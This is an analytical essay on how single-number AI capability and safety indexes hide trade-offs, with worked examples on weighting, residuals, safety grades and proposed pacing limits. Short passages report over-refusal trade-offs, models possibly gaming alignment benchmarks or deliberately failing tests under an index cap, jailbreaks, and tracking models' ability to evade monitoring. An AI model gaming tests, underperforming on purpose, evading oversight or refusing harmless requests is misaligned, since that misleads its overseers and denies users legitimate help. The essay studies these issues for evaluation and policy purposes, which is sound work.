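When an index is a weighted average of n component scores, there are n − 1 independent ways to change the scores without changing the index. You can change all but one score however you like, then adjust the last to cancel the effect, as long as every score stays between 0 and 100. The Intelligence Index has ten components (nine benchmarks, of which AA-Omniscience supplies two components), so there are nine such ways. If changes in the ten components were unrelated and similar in size, on average nine-tenths of the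 squared change would have no effect on the index. The real share is smaller, because models tend to improve on most benchmarks together.

### Better answers, lower score

Improving any component of a weighted average raises the total. But better answers don't always raise it, because one component may be a ratio, which can get worse even when the answers improve.

Claude Fable 5.1's results on AA-Omniscience correspond to about 2,016 right answers, 714 wrong ones and 270 refusals to answer. Suppose a new version answered 100 of those 270 questions correctly and changed nothing else. Its accuracy would rise by 3.3 points, which would add 0.33 to the index. But its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it did not get right, would rise from 72.6% (714 of 984) to 80.8% (714 of 884), which would subtract 0.41. Its index score would fall by about 0.08, even though it gave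 more right answers and no more wrong ones.

A model can answer more questions correctly and still get a lower index score. Let a be its accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions. If a small share d of all questions changes from refusals to right answers, the index gains 10d for accuracy and loses about 5hd/(1 − a) for hallucination. The total falls if h is greater than 2(1 − a). For Claude Fable 5.1, h is 0.726 and 2(1 − a) is 0.656, so the total would fall. For Claude Fable 5, the figures are 0.636 and 0.692, so the same small improvement would raise it.

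The effect is tiny, and a real improvement would probably also correct some wrong answers. Correcting 100 wrong answers instead would add about 0.49 points. But the example shows that a reader can't always tell from an index's published weights what it rewards, because that can depend on a model's current performance.

### How much a benchmark responds to ability

How much a gain in capability raises a benchmark score also depends on the model's current score. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, a score of p rises with capability at a rate of αp(1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope, because the derivative of the logistic function σ is σ(1 − σ). The table gives the result for an invented benchmark with α = 3.

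| Current score | Approximate rise from a capability gain of 0.1 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 7.5 points |
| 80% | 4.8 points |
| 95% | 1.4 points |
| 99% | 0.3 points |

In Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of capability of each other. On this benchmark, that range would cover about 15 points if centered on a score of 50%, but only about 3 points if centered on 95%. A reader who saw only the second set of scores might conclude the models were nearly equal.

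This also changes how much each benchmark influences an average. A model might score 50% on one benchmark and 95% on another with the same weight and slope. If its capability rises slightly, about 84% of the rise in its average comes from the first benchmark. As models improve, each benchmark's influence changes even though the published weights stay the same.

Random error shrinks near the top of the scale too, but not by as much. For N independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by the rate at which the score rises with capability gives the standard error of the capability estimate, 1/(α√(Np(1 − p))). This is about 2.3 times as large at a score of 95% as at 50%, so a benchmark needs about 5.3 times as many questions to measure a model's capability as precisely at 95%.

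Mistakes in an answer key do not shrink in this way. With α = 3, a one-point error in the score shifts the estimated capability by about 0.013 units when the score is 50% and by 0.07 units when it is 95%. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the same error equals about nine days of progress at 50% and nearly seven weeks at 95%.

### Residuals

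A model's residual on a benchmark is its actual score minus its predicted score, not its actual score minus the index. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with 13.0 for science and a total of 26.0. The model may be weak in science, or the science tests may be hard enough that 13.0 is normal for a model with that total. Only a comparison with other models can show which explanation is right.

Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with those their formula predicted. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was 0.71, so the predictions accounted for about 71% of the variance between models. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it was 0.81. This is a good fit for a formula with one number per model, but predictions for individual models can still be well off. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.81 implies a typical error of about 9 points,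 and 0.71 implies about 11. Errors on new results would probably be larger, because Ho and colleagues used these same scores to fit the formula.

On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

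A single residual may be due to chance, so it helps to combine several from one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to do this for mathematics and software engineering, which is to keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimate the model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a value of 160 for mathematics and 155 in general does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general value of 160.

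The gap between those two values understates how uneven the model is, because the general value already includes the mathematics results. If mathematics made up a third of the evidence, the other results alone would give a value of about 152.5, which is 7.5 below the mathematics value instead of 5.

Using this method, Epoch AI found that Claude models are better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall scores imply. The comparison is with other AI models, so it doesn't mean Claude is bad at mathematics by human standards.

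Epoch AI warns that these indexes cannot show whether AI is improving faster in one field than another, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace. A model's score on one of these indexes can also be based on as few as two benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty partly by repeatedly resampling each model's results, but two results can be drawn in only three combinations, so the resulting interval is rough at best.

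### When the weights change

Recalculating a ranking with different weights is an easy way to check whether it depends on them. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 models that used software tools to answer financial questions. Their overall score is the average of nine measures, such as whether the model chose the right tools and whether its final answer was correct. They left out each measure in turn, rebalanced the groups of measures, and replaced the average with the median.

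The ranking barely changed. The lowest reported value of Kendall's τ was 0.974. This measure is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so at that value only one pair changed places. The same three models stayed on top throughout. When a different AI model was the judge, two pairs changed places.

Larger changes to the weights can still matter to a particular user. Claude Opus 4.6 came first overall, but GPT-5.4 did best on the correctness of the final answer. Based on the published scores, GPT-5.4 would rank first if the weight of that measure rose from 11% to more than about 48%. Someone who wants correct answers and doesn't mind how the model finds them might well choose such a weight. The lowest-ranked model, Qwen-3.5-9B, had perfect scores on both efficiency measures, apparently because it used so few tools. Those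 two measures would need about 93% of the weight to put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and it is hard to imagine a user wanting that.

*StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that run online stores, also found a stable ranking. Its score combines business results (70%), reliability (20%) and continuity (10%). The top four of seven models kept their order when reliability counted for 40%, and when only business results counted. The published figures suggest that this is because those four models come in the same order on business results and on reliability, and all seven have almost the same continuity score. No reasonable set of weights could reorder the top four, so the stable ranking is better evidence about these models than about the choice of weights.

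Other rankings are only partly stable. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models change the way they speak when prompted, the same four models ranked highest under every combined score tried. The order of the top three depended on the weights used in the score, and the differences between them were within the margin of error.

First place on the Open LLM Leaderboard was much less secure. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, 23 models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH, the mathematics benchmark. That is still in the top tenth, but someone choosing a model for mathematics had hundreds of better options.

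Sha and Zhao also removed one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, whose results were almost the same as another's in the set. The leader dropped to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Yet Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.946, so fewer than 3% of pairs changed order. In FinTrace, the top three stayed the same at a similar τ. A high τ is therefore weak evidence that the leader would stay first, especially on a leaderboard with thousands of closely matched models.

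Benchmarks also have internal weights, since a test with more law questions gives more weight to law. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built sets of 1,000 questions with four mixes of subjects and repeated this 100 times. Changing the mix altered models' ranks and sometimes reversed which of two models came out ahead. A publisher who tests only the weights between benchmarks would miss these changes.

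For a reader choosing between two models, the weight at which they change places is more useful than any overall measure of the ranking's stability. In StoreBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol under the published weights. If the weight on continuity stays at 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes it once the weight on reliability exceeds about 31%. A store owner can compare that figure with their own priorities, but can do little with a correlation between two rankings.

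## What a single safety score hides

A store owner who chooses a shopkeeping agent using a badly weighted capability score ends up with a worse agent. A badly weighted safety score can do more damage, because the people harmed may never have chosen the model. Users can also work around uneven capability by sending mathematics to one model and translation to another, but nobody can steer attackers away from the subject on which a model is least safe.

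### Ten hazard categories

Suppose testers send two chat models 100 risky prompts in each of ten hazard categories. The first model answers 99% of the prompts safely in every category. The second answers all of them safely in nine categories and 90% in the tenth.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 99% | 99% |
| Geometric mean | 99% | 98.95% |
| Worst category | 99% | 90% |
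| Chance of at least one unsafe answer in 20 attempts in the tenth category | 18% | 88% |

The last row assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which exaggerates the effect of repeating nearly the same request. Even so, someone who wants help with the tenth category would clearly do better with the second model. The geometric mean heavily penalized an uneven model in the earlier capability example, but it barely does so here because 90 is proportionally close to 100.

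The mean is sometimes the right measure. If the prompts come from ordinary users and arrive evenly across categories, and every unsafe answer does equal harm, both models cause the same expected harm, with ten unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts. But if an unsafe answer in the tenth category does w times as much harm as one elsewhere, the first model's total harm is 9 + w and the second's is 10w, so the second is worse whenever w is greater than 1. The second model may well be safer if the tenth category is bad financial advice, but it is clearly less safe if that category is help with biological weapons.

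Reporting only the worst category makes the result more sensitive to noise. With 100 prompts per category, a model whose true rate is 99% in every category has a 56% chance of scoring 97% or lower in at least one by luck. A score of 90% is far too low to be luck, but smaller dips need to be tested with more prompts before anyone draws conclusions.

### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs the safety benchmark AILuminate. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, testers send a chat system a set of prompts, and other AI models judge which responses violate a written standard. The percentage of responses that violate it determines a grade on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. MLCommons lists twelve hazard categories, and each test is one prompt and one response.

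Most of the grades are relative to a reference, which MLCommons bases on two "accessible" (readily available) models. Under the version 1.0 cutoffs, a system with at most 0.1% violations is Excellent. Any other system is Very Good if it has fewer than half as many violations as the reference, Good if it has up to one and a half times as many, Fair if it has up to three times as many, and Poor if it has more.

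This rule can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reference violates the standard on 3% of prompts in every category, and all categories have equally many prompts. A new system violates it on 0.5% of prompts in each of eleven categories and 12% in the twelfth. Its overall rate is about 1.5%, just under half the reference's, so its overall grade is Very Good. In the twelfth category it has four times as many violations as the reference, so its grade there is Poor. A buyer who sees only the overall grade would miss this, although the separate hazard grades would show it.

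MLCommons chose simple grades to distill the results into something "a nonexpert can actually understand", as project leader Peter Mattson told AIwire in *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). MLCommons also warns that the prompts are artificial, that the benchmark doesn't test sustained conversations, that the uncertainty is substantial, and that a good grade means lower risk than current accessible models rather than no risk.

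The grade also describes only behavior under ordinary prompting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate in standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested under jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, described in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Keeping it separate seems right, because in a combined grade, good behavior on ordinary prompts would offset weak defenses against jailbreaks.

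### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) explains that an independent panel of experts evaluated the companies' practices for the previous edition. These are the grades of the top four companies in the latest edition.

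| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

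All four score lowest on existential safety, which covers preparation for losing control of very powerful AI. The published figures fit a plain average of the six domains, with each score rounded down to a letter. If the institute combines them this way, Anthropic's existential safety score could fall from a D+ to zero and its overall grade would still be a C+, at about 2.4. The other five domains would average about 2.9, a B-.

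Grading each company by its worst domain would discard almost everything else. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would get an F because of their grades in existential safety. This would highlight the most worrying domain but give Meta no credit in the domains where it does more than Mistral.

Letter grades add a smaller distortion. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C since the winter edition, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+, so the actual decline may have been trivial. A letter can also stay the same when something important changes. Anthropic kept its C+, although Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

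eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs, since they also cover governance and transparency. A company could therefore have the best grade in this index and a model with a poor grade from AILuminate, and neither grade would be wrong.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A chat system that refused every prompt would produce hardly any violations, so it would get a very high score on a benchmark like AILuminate, even though it would be useless. Measuring that failure requires a second rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

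The two rates are linked because a model often can't tell what a request is for. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous together may come from a worried parent or a poisoner. If a developer makes the model more cautious, it refuses more harmful requests and more harmless ones. In *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 across models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. Stanford HAI also cites later studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

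A score that averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered hides the trade-off between them. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 11% of harmless ones scores 94, and so does a model that refuses 90% and 2%. The table shows what each would do with a million requests, of which 1,000 were harmful.

| Result | Cautious model | Permissive model |
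| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | 109,890 | 19,980 |

The cautious model prevents 90 harmful answers but adds 89,910 refusals, or 999 for each harmful answer prevented. That tradeoff would be unreasonable if the harmful requests were for insults, but perhaps well worth it if they were for nerve agents. The score of 94 shows neither the tradeoff nor the severity of the harm, and it treats harmful and harmless requests as equally common.

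This trade-off isn't fixed, unlike the conflict between areas and angles on a map. A model that understands requests better can refuse more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones. But a reader needs both refusal rates to tell whether a new model has improved in this way or has only become more cautious.

### When safety benchmarks measure capability

A safety score may also measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis to combine each model's capability benchmark results into a single score, for dozens of models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

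"Safetywashing" found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, closely followed models' general capability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in general and present its higher scores on those tests as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Other benchmarks, such as measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), were much less related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

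A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still measure something that matters. If more capable models give fewer false answers, their users benefit whatever the cause. But the benchmark then adds little to a capability index, and averaging several such benchmarks into a safety score makes the most capable models look the safest almost automatically. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report the correlation and concentrate on safety problems that general progress does not solve.

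By 2026 the main worry had shifted to whether models were learning the tests. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game these benchmarks. Checking whether scores correlate with capability would not settle this, because a model could learn to behave well on tests it recognizes without becoming more capable or safer.

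### Separate thresholds

Leading developers don't use an overall grade to decide what precautions a dangerous capability needs. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some of them specify dangerous capabilities in advance and use test results in decisions about developing or releasing a model. In one such test, for biological weapons, novices attempt a simulated sequence of key steps with and without the model's help, and testers measure how much more often they succeed with it.

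OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a technical report published with the model in February 2026, shows how one model's safety results can differ by field. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology and, for the first time with any of its models, in cybersecurity, but judged that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. Each High rating calls for safeguards in its own field, so not reaching High in self-improvement didn't remove the need for safeguards in cybersecurity.

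An average could hide a high-risk score in one field. If a score of 70 out of 100 in any field called for extra safeguards, a model with 95 in biology and 55 in both cybersecurity and AI research would need them. But its mean is 68.3, so a rule requiring safeguards at a mean of 70 would not cover it. Setting a separate threshold for each field would fix this.

Thresholds lose information too. A model just below a threshold gets the same verdict as one far below it, and a danger with no threshold gets no verdict. Thresholds also depend on tests hard enough to show what a model can't do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that companies justify releases partly by citing upper limits on a model's risk. Once a model passes nearly every available test, companies can no longer use low scores to show that its risk is limited.

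Outsiders then find the evidence harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. From a separate verdict on AI research, readers can learn which danger is at issue, but not how firmly the evidence supports the verdict.

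### Capability indexes as triggers

Anthropic also uses a capability index in its risk assessments. The notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to track capability over time when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so outsiders can't recalculate the values.

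An index is well suited to checking for one source of risk, AI speeding up AI research. If that is happening, capabilities should rise faster than before, and the index's trend should steepen. But more computing power or more researchers could also steepen the trend, so the index can't identify the cause. It is even less useful for judging whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen.

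Anthropic and OpenAI recently debated which measure could serve as a limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. The limits would depend on pretraining loss, or perplexity, "and other measurements". Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's case for using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

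Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The post calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), from a Japanese news site, lists some of the post's figures.

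| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against training any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index values were 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends can be compared across companies, not the values themselves.

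Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, but it would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still consider a perplexity limit better than no limit and would use it as one of several measures.

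The third objection is that a limit on one stage of training would push companies toward the other. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit intended to make AI safer could therefore shift effort to a riskier kind of training while the official number stayed within bounds.

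These objections make a strong case against using loss alone, and to some extent they apply to a capability index too. A company that must stay below an index value has a reason to let its model fail some of the tests. Kaplan himself wants companies to track three things rather than a single index: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly reports separately on how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

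In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that AI's share of development work and our ability to monitor these systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. That seems right, because two models with the same index value can differ greatly in how often they evade monitoring and how closely their companies supervise them. If regulators acted on the index alone, they would treat both models the same.

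### A legal limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act, a draft law in the United States Congress, would let a government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The office could instead limit the inputs to development, and it could also require "meaningful human oversight" (discussion draft, quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

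The passage does not specify a measure of growth, and the choice would matter a lot. A percentage limit on Epoch AI's index would mean little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 points on the index, so a limit of 10 points a year would let the horizon quadruple every year. If the office instead let the horizon only double each year, the index could rise about 5 points. Refitting the index, as Epoch AI regularly does, could also change the measured growth.

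Regulators who only limited the index's overall growth would also miss a sudden advance in one field. If cybersecurity counted for a tenth of a weighted average, a 40-point jump there would raise the index by only 4 points, and slower progress elsewhere could keep overall growth within the limit.

The bill also includes safeguards besides an index, however. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also describes incident reporting and civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Evaluators inside the companies could notice the jump in cybersecurity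 directly, whatever happened to the average. But apart from the emergency powers, most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

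## Whether a single score can honestly stand alone

If a law capped AI progress by an index, the index's publisher would clearly owe people an account of what it misses. But buyers, investors and journalists already rely on such numbers, so the question doesn't have to wait for a law. The case for requiring an account goes like this:

1. When benchmarks disagree about which of two models is better, any single number computed from them loses some of those comparisons.
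2. Readers cannot recover the lost comparisons from the number.
3. The publisher can work out what the number has lost.
4. Readers act on the number.
5. Therefore, the publisher should state the loss beside the number.

The premises are factual and the conclusion is about what someone ought to do, so the argument needs one more premise to connect them. A plausible one is that people who publish a number for others to rely on should correct a false impression it is likely to give, if the correction is easy to make. Most people would accept this for a food label or a company's accounts. The strength of the duty then depends on how likely the false impression is and how hard it is to correct.

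### Testing the premises

A single number loses some comparisons between models, almost as a matter of logic. If model A does better on a coding test and model B does better on a science test, an index can rank A first, rank B first or rank them equally, and each of these rankings contradicts at least one of the tests.

How often this happens depends on the data. Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between the twelve benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation rank one pair of models in five in opposite orders. An equal-weight average of all twelve does better, but it still reverses a typical benchmark's order for about one pair in seven. For a hundred models and nine benchmarks, that would be roughly 6,000 of the 44,550 possible comparisons. Some of these reversals would come from luck in the benchmarks'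 own results rather than from the index.

Nobody can recover the lost comparisons from a single score. Epoch AI partly remedies this with a chart that converts a value on its index into an expected score on each benchmark. But two models with the same value get the same expected scores, so the chart cannot show how they differ.

The publisher can work out much of what a single score loses, because anyone with the full table of scores can count the contradicted comparisons, list the largest residuals and find the weights at which two models change places. Zhu suggests that leaderboard operators also run two tests on each new benchmark and publish the results. In the first, they adjust all the scores for release date and check whether the new benchmark forms a factor of its own. In the second, they hide the new benchmark's scores and check whether several factors predict them better than a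 plain average does. A benchmark that passes neither test is mostly measuring general progress again.

None of this covers abilities that the table's benchmarks don't test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams entered AI agents for industrial maintenance. On planning tasks, the public ranking correlated at 0.69 with the ranking on hidden tasks, where average scores were 11.3 points lower. On execution tasks the correlation was −0.13, but only 13 teams had both results, and the uncertainty interval ran from about −0.64 to 0.45. A publisher can therefore report how much information an index loses from its own benchmarks, but can only guess how much it misses about performance on a buyer's work.

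The evidence that readers act on the number is mostly anecdotal. Zhu writes that these rankings inform what organizations buy and what regulators examine, but the study doesn't measure either. Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" after noting that it scored about the same as much larger models. The investment site 24/7 Wall St. inferred from a two-point gap that Claude Sonnet 5.5's work on most real-world tasks would feel "indistinguishable" from Claude Opus 5.5's (*Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The gap can't support that conclusion, because it could come from a 13-point gap on a single benchmark with a weight of 15%. A month later, Sonnet 5.5 led every model, including Opus 5.5, on the office projects in AA-Briefcase. The site did warn readers that Sonnet's heavy use of output tokens would raise their bills.

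### The case for a bare number

One argument for reporting a single score alone is that one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. This argument is stronger for tracking progress over several years than for choosing between models released around the same time. Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of these differences, but that what it misses still justifies reporting the benchmarks separately.

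Publishers also often print the components beside the total. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, it gave the weights, named the leader on each benchmark and noted that no single model leads them all. The company can't fairly be accused of hiding anything, but readers still have to work out for themselves whether different weights would change the ranking, and few will do so.

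Many people also see the score elsewhere, without the table, so those who repeat it share the duty of disclosure. Raschka's gallery of language models does this well. Besides the category scores, it shows the index version and the date of the data, and it leaves a category blank if an input is missing. The drawback is that only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a version 5 total in early November, because scores from older versions could not be used in place of new ones.

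A third defense of a single score is that decisions need a single ranking. A company with one contract to award has to choose one model, and a list of trade-offs doesn't settle which one. But the company needs a ranking that suits its own work, which may differ from everyone else's. Artificial Analysis seems to accept this, since it publishes separate indexes for law, healthcare, finance and other fields.

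A threshold can serve different buyers better than a ranking. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, studied agents on tau2-bench, a customer service test, and subtracted a penalty for cost from each agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with no penalty, but the cheaper o4-mini overtook it once the penalty exceeded 0.0514 of a success per dollar. This means o4-mini is the better choice for a buyer who values a completed task at less than about $19, and Claude is the better choice above that. Both models are old, and the figure ignores sampling error, but the same calculation works for current models.

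The case for a single ranking is stronger when many people have to share it. Researchers who track progress over several years need a common scale, and a different index for each reader would help them little.

Finally, long caveats probably go unread, which is a good reason not to treat a long methodology page as adequate disclosure. Short caveats can also fail when they are too general, like the warning Artificial Analysis attaches to its index. A useful caveat is short, specific and ideally placed beside the number, as in "58 and 57, too close to call", which takes barely more room than "58 beats 57".

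Even if these replies are right, publishers still have a modest duty to state briefly the few losses most likely to change a reader's decision. Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone doesn't make a score dishonest. But a publisher misleads readers by presenting a score as a way to compare models and letting them treat a one-point lead as settled when the data don't support that.

### Where the comparison with maps fails

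An index differs from a map in several ways, and some of them weaken the case for disclosing its distortions. Maps make the duty to disclose seem obvious, because nobody expects a cartographer to deny that Greenland is too large on a Mercator map.

The case for disclosure is stronger for an index than for a map. A reader who doubts a map can invert the projection to recover the original coordinates, but an index can't be inverted to recover the scores it combines, so its readers depend on the publisher for them.

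The globe has a known shape, while capability has no agreed scale. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. A plain average treats every question as equally informative and every mistake as random. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can give two models different ability estimates even if they answer the same number of questions correctly, depending on which ones they get right. A third approach describes capability as a list of separate skills. In one of Jo and Wilson's examples, answering 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A model that can add but not subtract will probably get it wrong, and an average doesn't show which skill was missing.

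Nobody has defined the capability that the index is supposed to measure, so it is harder to argue that the score distorts it. But publishers then have more reason to say what the score is for, because readers can't find that out anywhere else.

The distortion in a map projection is fixed. The Mercator projection enlarges areas fourfold at 60° north on every copy, so a label describing that distortion never needs updating. The information lost when benchmark results are combined into an index depends on which models and tests are included. This difference weakens any argument about indexes that relies on the theorem about maps.

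The loss can also change from one version of an index to the next, so a publisher has to date any statement about it and keep it current. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 points between its lowest and highest effort settings. In version 5 it gained 20, so a reader relying on the old figure would have underestimated the gain by half.

Benchmark scores are also noisy, whereas a cartographer can calculate a projection's distortion as precisely as they like. Some contradicted comparisons are due to chance, which weakens the claim that every one is a real loss. Noise also gives publishers something else to disclose, because a reader can't tell from two index values alone whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce.

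### Developers respond to an index

Unlike continents, which don't change in response to maps, AI developers respond to benchmarks, and they can see from an index's weights which benchmarks matter most. In version 5, FrontierCode counts three times as much as GDP.pdf, so a company that wants a higher total has a reason to work on programming before document reading. This is harmless, or even good, if the model really gets better at programming, but it is a problem if the model learns the test and its score rises faster than its ability.

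In September, Artificial Analysis said it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". Tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of its index in version 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5. Epoch AI warns that its own index may overestimate models whose developers optimized for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, Epoch AI's index understates the gap between open and proprietary models.

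The launch of version 5 is only weak evidence for this. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5, just as private tests became the majority. But the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released its weights, scored 37% and 34% on them, while the leaders scored 68% and 63%. Tuning for public tests should have narrowed those gaps. The difficulty of the two tests more likely explains them, although both tests were new to the index, so developers may have had little time to prepare.

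Disclosure therefore has a drawback for an index that it doesn't have for a map, because published weights help anyone who wants to tune a model to the index. Hiding the weights wouldn't help much, because an outsider with the component scores and totals of enough models could estimate them by solving a set of linear equations. Ordinary readers, meanwhile, wouldn't know what the total meant. Keeping the questions private protects an index better. Publishing residuals may even discourage tuning, since a model trained for one test will tend to have a large residual on it, although readers can't tell from the residual alone whether the cause is tuning or a real strength.

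Patel and colleagues would change the ranking to reward models whose results carry over to unfamiliar tasks. They propose checking this with held-out tasks, with whole categories of equipment left out, and with reworded versions of the same requests. Their proposed score starts with an agent's average and subtracts penalties for uneven results and for a rank that changes between these checks. This is sensible to measure, but the score is another weighted sum. They have not yet set its weights, and it would need its own disclosure.

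### What publishers report now

Most benchmark papers report less than this argument requires. *Measuring what matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks. According to Zhu, it found that 16.0%, or about 71, gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These figures describe benchmarks rather than indexes, but any uncertainty the benchmarks leave unreported also affects an index built from them.

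Ryan Burnell and colleagues called for fuller reporting in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023). They asked researchers to break results down by task features and to release results for individual test items so that others could analyze them.

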